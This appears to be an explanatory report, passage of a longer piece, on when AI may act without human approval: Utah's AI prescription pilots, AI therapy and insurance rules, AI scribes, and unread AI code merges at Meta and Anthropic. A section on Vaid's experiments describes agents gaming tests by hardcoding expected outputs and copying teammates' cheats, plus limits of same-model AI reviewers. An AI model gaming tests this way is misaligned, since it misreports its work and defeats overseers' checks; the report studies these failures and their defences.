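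The first physicians' objections seem to contain some information. The second physicians shared about a third of them, well above the 9% rate at which the first physicians objected overall. But the second physicians may have been more suspicious of these cases if they knew a colleague had objected.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the renewals were safe, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, both physicians might have been unaware of it.

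There is little evidence yet about patients' health. About three months into the trial, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But physicians were approving every prescription, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about what would happen without them. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit.

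Physicians thought 31% of the cases the AI passed to them didn't need their review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients an appointment, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version. Mello has warned that a company may change its product substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

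Doctronic's signed agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum. Utah did set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Even at 97% agreement, Doctronic's early results would fail the first test. Wrongly renewing a psychiatric drug may be more dangerous than wrongly renewing the average drug on Doctronic's list, but that list also includes antidepressants.

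### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring its system, and it must cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed. An injured patient can still sue the company. The state has given up only its own enforcement of certain licensing rules.

Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name. The office's FAQ describes this physician as accountable and says that the usual licensing standards are "untouched". But in the signed Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to act, even for unprofessional conduct, against a clinician who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. The patient could still sue that clinician. The promise matters little in phase one, when physicians review the cases themselves, but it would matter in the later phases.

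Doctronic tried to limit its liability much further in its terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The FAQ now says that companies in the trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or set aside their own funds.

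Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts haven't settled whether an AI company owes patients the same duty as a physician, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every renewal is a clinical decision that requires reconsidering the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

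The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. Its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal, that the AI asked about the same risks, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board is only advisory, so it couldn't stop the trial, but the state invited it to review the data.

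The state's main answer to the board's worry about renewals without a physician was weak, because a physician's approval in phase one doesn't show that dropping that approval in phase two will be safe.

A better answer, in the office's memorandum, is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. The realistic alternative to the AI may be a hurried physician or no renewal at all, rather than the careful physician the board compared it with.

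However, the memorandum concedes that a full medical record is most useful for long-term illnesses, which are the ones Doctronic treats. A history of filled prescriptions won't show that a patient's kidneys are failing. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's records or arrange a video appointment with a clinician. It recommended that Doctronic offer both but let patients decline, because many people in Utah have no regular doctor and a strict requirement could exclude those who need the service most.

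The American College of Physicians took a more conditional position than the board, urging it to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe, effective and equitable, with physician oversight and reporting of harm. The state has since started an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board. The evaluation will be much more useful if it tracks patients' health as well as checking Doctronic's figures.

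### First prescriptions for acne

An AI that renews a prescription can rely on an earlier physician's diagnosis and choice of drug, but one that writes the first prescription has to make both decisions. Utah has allowed Nolla Health to try this for non-severe acne. The AI evaluates photographs of the patient's face and their medical information, then chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance.

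ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial with three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The trial is due to end on 5 October 2027.

The office's FAQ gives a partly different and stricter account, in which two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Before moving to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a condition that should make it stop. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations, but a clinician could agree with a treatment and still have missed something important about the patient.

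Acne is a sensible place to start because a bad choice of cream will usually do little lasting harm. The AI may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. These restrictions probably protect patients more than the first stage does, since 100 patients are too few to reveal most rare harms.

### Utah cannot waive federal law

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah has waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. An immediate federal shutdown of the trials is therefore unlikely, but they still aren't legal under federal law.

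The first unresolved question is who may prescribe. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. A physician clearly meets that requirement in phase one, but it is less clear whether a physician still does when the AI sends the prescription and the physician contributes only a name. A 2025 bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state and the FDA both authorised it, which suggests that the bill's sponsor did not think existing law clearly allowed AI to prescribe.

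The second question is whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's authorisation. The exemption for software that supports clinicians seems a poor fit once the AI acts without a clinician, and Nolla's system also analyses images. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised both questions about Nolla in ASCO AI in Oncology. If the FDA changed its position, Utah's agreement with the company would be no defence.

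### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Under the law, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and nobody may offer AI therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. But they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions alone, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

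A therapist's sign-off is enough for an AI-written treatment plan but not for a chatbot's conversation with a client. One practical reason is that a therapist can read a plan before anyone acts on it, but approving each chatbot reply before the client sees it would take about as long as doing the therapy.

The Illinois law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including AI, which is mainly the capability ground. But as with the bans on unauthorised legal practice, a company can't get an exemption by showing that its product works. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, reduced depression symptoms more than being on a waiting list did. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, and staff monitored the conversations and intervened when necessary. It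 is therefore decent evidence for supervised AI therapy, which Illinois also bans, but weak evidence for leaving a suicidal person alone with a chatbot.

The ban may also push people towards less suitable products. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it probably doesn't cover general chatbots that aren't advertised as therapists. Someone who can't afford a therapist may then confide in a product that wasn't designed or tested for that purpose. Utah regulates mental health chatbots more lightly. A 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits how they handle personal information.

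### Why insurers need a clinician to say no

American health insurers often require *prior authorisation*, in which a doctor asks the insurer to confirm that it will cover a treatment before the patient receives it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in this process but bars the AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. A 2026 Washington State law also leaves such denials to clinicians.

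Insurers can usually let software approve a request, though SB 1120 is slightly ambiguous about this. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, but the law's explicit ban on AI decisions doesn't mention approvals.

The capability ground explains most of the difference between approvals and denials. An insurer loses money when its software wrongly approves a scan, so it has a good reason to fix the software. If the software wrongly denies the scan, the insurer saves money and the patient goes without. The health policy organisation KFF found that people appealed fewer than 12% of denied requests in 2023 in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that mainly cover older Americans. About 82% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Unappealed denials were probably sounder on average, but there were many of them.

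Greater accuracy wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the insurer decides how cautious the software should be and could set even an excellent model to deny every doubtful request. A clinician who could lose their licence has some reason to resist, though perhaps not much if the insurer pays their salary.

Liability is a weaker explanation for requiring a clinician. Patients insured through an employer can often recover only the refused benefit, even if the refusal made them much sicker, so it helps to have a clinician who can be disciplined. But the law could make insurers pay for the harm without putting a clinician in charge of each denial.

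Legitimacy is also part of the reason. People who are refused treatment want reasons and someone to argue with, whereas few people ask why their treatment was approved. But a right to appeal to a human would meet most of that need without requiring a human to make the first decision.

Utah's renewal trial follows the same pattern: the AI may eventually approve a renewal alone, but it must pass doubtful cases to a physician. The skin cancer software DERM does the opposite when it ends a patient's urgent referral without a clinician. However, biopsies and later diagnoses can show how many cancers DERM misses, and no equivalent test exists for whether a treatment was medically necessary.

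Requiring a clinician's sign-off doesn't guarantee a careful decision. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed this description of its process. SB 1120 would make such a practice hard to defend because it requires the clinician to consider the patient's history, but it sets no minimum time for doing so.

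### Signing the notes that AI writes

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. In American hospitals that treat Medicare patients, the person responsible for the care must authenticate each entry in the record. Under Medicare's guidance on signatures, the clinician signs an AI-drafted note just as they would sign one from a human scribe, and doesn't have to say what wrote it. The clinician who signs is responsible for the note even if they never read it.

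Asgari and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for the AI scribe company Tortus, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The clinicians found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of these errors were serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. They also judged that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained information that the AI should have included in the notes but left out. These rates are averages over 18 setups, and the best setups did considerably better.

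At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one error if the errors were independent. Palm and colleagues (2025) got a similar result when they tested an AI scribe on recordings of 97 appointments. Reviewers found invented material in 31% of the AI's notes, compared with 20% of those that human experts wrote from the same recordings. Newer models may well do better, but the experts' results show that notes written by people can also be unreliable.

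The clinician was at the appointment, so they are better placed to catch these errors than a radiologist is to catch a wrong scan result. That advantage fades quickly if they sign 20 notes at the end of the day. Omitted symptoms are harder to catch than invented ones because the clinician has to remember them without seeing them in the note.

Errors in notes can also affect other people's later decisions. An invented allergy could stop a prescription renewal, and a missing symptom could give an insurer a reason to refuse a scan. The clinician who reviews that refusal will have only the note to rely on.

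## When can AI-written code be merged without a person reading it?

Meta and Anthropic already merge some AI-written code that no person has read. They mostly limit this to changes their systems rate as low-risk. For most code, only company policy requires a second engineer to approve a change.

Mistakes in code are also easier to undo than mistakes in medicine, where a hospital can't take back a missed cancer. Engineers can *revert* a bad change, which restores the earlier version. This makes AI work that no person has checked much easier to defend in code than in medicine, though a revert won't recover leaked passwords or refund a customer.

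### The two jobs of code review

After finishing a change, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines added and removed. Colleagues comment, the programmer revises the change, and it merges into the main code once a reviewer approves it.

Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes code review as a way to find and fix problems before they reach customers and to spread understanding of the code across the team.

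Finding problems falls under the capability ground, but engineers would still need to understand the code even if AI wrote it faultlessly. They have to know roughly how their product works to decide what to change next or to repair it when something unexpected breaks. But they can learn just as much from a change the day after it merges, so understanding the code doesn't require review before merging.

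AI makes both jobs harder by increasing the amount of code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, which implies roughly three times as much code per developer. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September.

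Code review has not sped up to match AI code generation. An engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing AI-written code takes three to four times as long as generating it. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with AI agents.

### How Meta's RADAR decides

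Meta's answer is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (a diff is Meta's name for a pull request). A change goes through these steps, and a failure at any of them normally sends it to a human reviewer:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change, which determines the rules that apply.
2. Fixed rules exclude some changes altogether, such as those to open-source code or to code that financial-reporting law covers.
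3. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live product.
4. A language model reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. It can approve the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
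5. Automated tests and other checks must give acceptable results.
6. The change merges. If a machine wrote it, RADAR first waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it.

The risk limits are percentiles. A limit at the 5th percentile admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores.

| Who or what wrote the change | Usual risk limit | Does an AI read each change? | Other conditions |
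|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional program that makes one fixed edit in many places | None | No | Engineers approve the program once |
| An AI following an approved runbook | 50th percentile | Yes | A clean 60-day record and a daily limit |
| Another AI source | 20th percentile | Yes | Approval of the source; runbooks also need the 60-day record |
| A person | 5th percentile | Yes | A suitable job and a place on an on-call rota |

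A *runbook* is a set of instructions that tells an AI how to do one kind of job, such as moving old code to a new framework. For its changes to be merged without a person reading them, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and people must have reverted and rejected few of its changes. It must also have merged enough changes in that time to make the record meaningful. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a history of reverts.

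People face a stricter limit than AI, probably because a runbook does the same narrow job thousands of times, so its record is a good guide to its next change. An engineer's record is a weaker guide, because someone who fixed a typo yesterday may rewrite the login system today. Unlike a runbook's record, a professional licence such as a doctor's covers a huge range of tasks and is little evidence of how well its holder does any one of them.

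A person who writes a change can also merge it at once if it passes the checks, and a colleague reads it afterwards. RADAR waives this retrospective review if the change passes a stricter set of checks.

Each part of Meta can adjust the limits. At least one has set its limit for machine-written changes so loosely that the risk score hardly matters, and relies on the language model instead.

### What RADAR's safety record shows

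RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that its revert rate is one third that of other changes and its incident rate is one fiftieth. They also report that its median time to close is "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long.

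RADAR selects the changes that were least likely to fail in the first place, so their lower incident rate compared with other changes doesn't show that merging code unread is safe.

Adams and colleagues give an example of the risk score's accuracy that shows how large this effect can be. If the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, it catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that engineers write 100,000 changes and 100 of them cause incidents:

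| | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

The flagged changes fail 13.5 times as often as the rest, and the groups differ only in how they were sorted. RADAR has several more filters, so selection could explain much of the fiftyfold gap.

Meta's way of counting may also make RADAR's results look better. Meta calculates the rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Any of those that never reached the live product couldn't have caused an incident.

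Meta later relaxed one risk limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th, and Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer. The newly eligible changes were riskier, so their safety record would have been better evidence. But Adams and colleagues give only one pair of safety figures for the whole period, and the average could hide a worse record among those changes.

A footnote may be more informative than the headline rates. Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand and, though the wording is unclear, seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, human review would have added little for these changes. But this is a hindsight judgement by people at the company that built the system.

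A randomised trial would remove the selection effect. Meta could take changes that have passed every RADAR check, send a random half to a human reviewer and merge the other half unread. Any difference in reverts or incidents would come from the human review. Incidents are rare, so the trial would need many changes, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

Instead of randomising, Meta could compare changes just below the risk limit, which merge unread, with those just above it, which a person reviews. The two groups are comparable because a change at the 49th percentile is hardly safer than one at the 51st.

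### No, one or two people at Anthropic

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Wang's October 2026 account of the team's review process, before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first one's work. More agents then search for bugs, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate pass checks for security problems.

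A classifier then determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. So even a change with one human approval may not have been checked by a second person, as it traditionally would be in code review.

Some files always need a person to review them. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated tests, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These exceptions are sensible because a billing error takes customers' money, a broken updater can stop the company from sending out a fix, and a bad edit to the test files could disable the other checks.

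Anthropic reached this point gradually. When it announced its AI reviewer in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it wrote that approving a pull request was "still a human call". The tool's main benefit then was more feedback. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

By July 2026, the Claude Code team was letting AI fully review some changes to the product's "outer layers", while designated owners still approved changes to the core. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explains that over more than six months, the team stopped having people review particular files once the AI was catching "100% of the issues there". When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the test cases that future versions of the AI reviewer must handle.

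This is a much better basis for dropping a check than a general impression that the AI has improved. However, the team can count only the issues that somebody noticed. Once people stop reading a file, they stop finding the problems the AI misses, and the next sign of one may be an outage. It would help to have people read a small random sample of the changes that would otherwise go unread.

The team accepts automation only if reverts and incidents do not rise. If they did, Wang says, the team would only have moved the human work from reviewing to repairing. From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%.

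These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of less human reading. The figure covers all changes, including those people read, and better models or a larger number of trivial edits could also have lowered the share. The number of bad changes may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, engineers would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

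### Does anyone still understand the code?

Revert and incident rates measure how well code review catches defects, but not how well it keeps people familiar with the codebase. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlighted the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in their head, and reported that practitioners were testing that claim.

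The software developer Chris Woodruff warns in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) that a company can make review look faster by letting one model approve another's work. The dashboard improves just as it would if people were reviewing better, but the company may find out months later that no one understood the change. In *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer writing for Atomic Object says their client now accepts an AI's approval as enough to merge. The developer regrets losing a favourite way to learn about unfamiliar parts of a system.

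Even before AI, nobody understood the whole of a large program. Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, made roughly this point when he told Willison that "no one knows every branching part of the codebase". A more realistic aim is for at least one person to understand each important part. That aim is harder to dismiss as unnecessary, because an engineer who has never read the payment code will be slow to repair it when it fails overnight, or to notice that an AI's repair is wrong.

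How much understanding engineers lose depends on which changes they don't read. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable at Meta for now, because RADAR's changes differ from those that people usually review. Few engineers would learn much from reviewing an AI's deletion of 400 unused functions, for example. Adams and colleagues accept that the trade-off may become less favourable as RADAR takes on more.

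### Review as a bottleneck

Most companies still have people read AI-written code, and the largest study of what happens then comes from the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. Their working paper of November 2026 follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. It compares firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using the fact that they did so at different times. Woodruff summarises the results for firms that adopted coding agents:

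| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from opening a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Work spent writing code | −22.7% |
| Work spent reviewing | +43.4% |

The firms produced a lot more code but finished only slightly more work. Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become the bottleneck. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, reported from an earlier version of the study that code quality did not seem to suffer.

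Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to AI by approving code without reading it, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He now describes review as a safeguard that works under heavy load. That is plausible, since reviewers seem to be sending back much of the extra code. But more comments may mean worse code rather than closer reading, and the study has no data on production incidents. Firms that pay for analytics may also be more careful than most.

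Chen and Stratton estimate that software output would rise 57.8% by 2031 if review kept its current pace, and 341.4% if review sped up as fast as coding. Forecasts that far ahead are very uncertain, but managers who see those two numbers will have a strong incentive to stop requiring human approval. Hiring more reviewers would help only to a limited extent, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, and new staff take time to learn it.

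*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also finds that people limit the gains. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, if AI became 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%. Because the two are needed together, producing more code with AI helps little while there are too few people for the later stages.

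Reviewers' own accounts are less reassuring than the bug counts. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Forty-seven percent said this had become more common since AI arrived, and 19% said it had become less common.

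Code can also look right but be wrong. One interviewee described an AI's fix to an email product that solved the reported problem but broke the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix.

In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards bigger questions, such as whether a change has the right design, and 14% disagreed. That is probably a better use of their time than checking for missing semicolons. But 62% said review now felt less like a chance to mentor colleagues, and one interviewee felt like "a pass through back to these LLMs".

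These findings don't necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton's, because a change can wait longer and receive more comments but still get a less careful reading than its reviewer would have liked. The survey had a response rate of only 9%, and overworked reviewers may have been especially keen to answer it or too busy to do so.

An AI assistant does not seem to be enough to relieve reviewers. In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and large majorities thought it improved their speed and quality. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. This is most likely because people with the longest queues turn to AI first, so the result doesn't show that the tools are useless. The most popular remedy was to make authors review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking for a colleague's time.

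### Can a second AI replace the human reader?

Many companies already use AI to review AI-written code. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and managers, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that they need a separate reviewer.

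In the same survey as the 47% figure, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the 47% does not mean that half of these companies have stopped reading code. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most would find it hard to tell whether either kind of review was working.

A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of serious bugs. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, and its misses are unrelated to the first one's, only 4% get past both. If the second is a copy that misses the same bugs, 20% still get through, and adding more copies doesn't change that. The same reasoning supports having both a radiologist and an AI read a mammogram.

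Every AI reviewer in the Claude Code process appears to be a version of Claude, and the developer who writes as paddo considers this its main weakness. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them each time. Paddo also looked at 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files.

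The 29 cases are rough evidence, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of them, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. There is also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have caught some of the same bugs. Still, a review by a different model is cheap enough to be worth trying without very strong evidence.

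Review by a different model isn't a guarantee either. On one of paddo's test changes, the models from every company failed. A human reader could help in such a case because people know things that aren't written down, such as why a customer needs an odd-looking feature. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study blamed many of the AI reviewers' mistakes on a lack of this kind of knowledge. More than half said that AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time.

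Companies will probably keep moving towards AI review. Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in beta in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers there who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the freedom to skip review until their record improves.

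### Cheating that spreads between agents

Besides making honest mistakes because of shared blind spots, AI agents sometimes cheat by writing code that passes the tests without doing what the tests are meant to check. For example, if a test expects the answer 12, the code may simply return 12. This undermines automated tests, which are one of the main safeguards in any system that merges unread code.

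*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions banned tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete, so an honest agent would either fail the faulty test or report the task.

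When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed the automatic check, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

In one of the experiments, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept or reject the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents it was checking. So a reviewer can catch cheating by agents that share its model, at least when the cheat is visible in the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the team's record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too, which gave the reviewer more cheats to catch.

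Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often real teams of agents would start cheating.

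Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the team's record did not show whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment, a later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, so that they cannot tailor answers to them. Hidden tests would still be needed with a human reviewer. If a person rejected a cheat but left it where other agents could read it, those agents might copy it, as they did when the AI rejected cheats. Deleting rejected code from the shared record might prevent this, but Vaid has not yet tested it.

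## Which software releases and agent actions still need a named person?

A company that wants to merge code that no one has read can usually change its own policy to allow it. It has less freedom when the code produces its accounts, handles card payments or flies an aircraft, because it must then also satisfy auditors, card companies or regulators. Some companies also keep a person in charge of certain AI agent actions on live systems, such as deleting customer data, because a mistake may be impossible to undo.

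| Task | Who approves | Where the requirement comes from | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a financial-reporting system | Usually someone other than the author | Controls that the company designs and auditors test | Liability and capability |
| Changing payment-card software | An authorised person; a program may do the code review | PCI DSS, which applies by contract | Capability for the review, liability for the approval |
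| Releasing flight software | Independent verifiers, then the regulator or its delegate | Aviation law and DO-178C | Capability |
| Releasing medical device software | The manufacturer | Device law and IEC 62304 | Capability |
| Contributing to the Linux kernel | The person who submits the code | Project policy | Liability |
| Letting an agent act on a live system | Nobody for most actions, a person for the riskiest | Company policy | Capability |

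### Code that produces the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify its financial reports. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. Neither section mentions code review, so the company can decide how to control changes to the software behind the reports, including whether a named person must approve them.

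Most companies rely partly on *separation of duties*, which means nobody can both make a change and put it into use. A programmer who could do both might alter the payment system to pay a fake supplier and keep the payment out of the accounts.

Auditors want evidence that such controls work. KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026) explains that auditors don't require companies to document and explain all their code. It also describes audits that fell short. At a manufacturer, the auditors didn't check whether the business had approved changes before they took effect or whether developers were testing their own work. They accepted a manager's description of the review process without inspecting any record of it. At an insurer, the auditors tested a manual process when the control was an automated workflow, and never looked at the settings that determined who could approve what.

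A company can automate much of the control, but whether an AI can replace the second person depends on why that person is there. FloQast, which sells accounting software, suggests that AI can provide a second check for accuracy but fits poorly where the aim is to deter fraud by making two people accountable to each other. In the fraud case, the reason for requiring a person is liability. Even an AI that makes no mistakes could write the change a dishonest employee asked for, and a company can't dismiss or prosecute an AI reviewer that lets it through.

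AI also makes it less obvious who the author is. If an engineer tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, the record may show an author and a separate reviewer, but one person controlled both steps. According to KPMG's slides, reviewing your own work can't count as a control. By the same reasoning, someone other than the engineer who directed the agent should approve the change.

COSO, the organisation behind the most common framework for assessing internal controls, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, companies should match human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use, and agree early with their auditors on what will count as evidence.

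BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* gives COSO's example of a manager who approves accounting entries that an AI has matched to supporting documents. The company is relying on the AI if the manager looks only at the AI's output, but not if the manager redoes the matching. Relying on the AI makes the controls over the AI system much more important to the audit.

Practice is also unsettled outside SOX, for example in SOC 2, a common security audit for service companies. In the forum post *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, someone planning to drop human approvers for some changes asks whether anyone has had an auditor accept this. Meta avoids the question for its own accounts by keeping code covered by financial-reporting law out of RADAR.

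### Code that handles card payments

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, binds businesses that handle card data, mainly through contracts with banks and card companies. It requires them to review custom software for security flaws before release. The review may be manual, automated or both, according to a note quoted by WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard.

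WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* sets extra conditions that apply to manual reviews but not to purely automated ones. The reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the author. Management must also approve the code before release, and "management" can mean anyone formally accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review therefore takes at least three people.

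An AI can probably count as the reviewer if it does the job the standard describes, but it is much harder to argue that it can be the approver. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* shows that every change to a live system in scope needs documented approval by "authorized parties", as well as security tests and a procedure for returning to a secure state if something fails.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* is more explicit, though not binding. It advises against giving AI any task that requires formally accepting responsibility, including management-level approval, because an AI can't take responsibility. It also advises against automating the whole path from writing software to deploying it. An AI may still inform a person's decision and carry it out afterwards.

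The guidance allows that decision to be very broad. Depending on the risk, a person might approve each system that an AI patches or give one blanket approval for all of them. Under a blanket approval, someone is answerable for a bad patch, but nobody will have looked at it before it takes effect.

### Aircraft and medical devices

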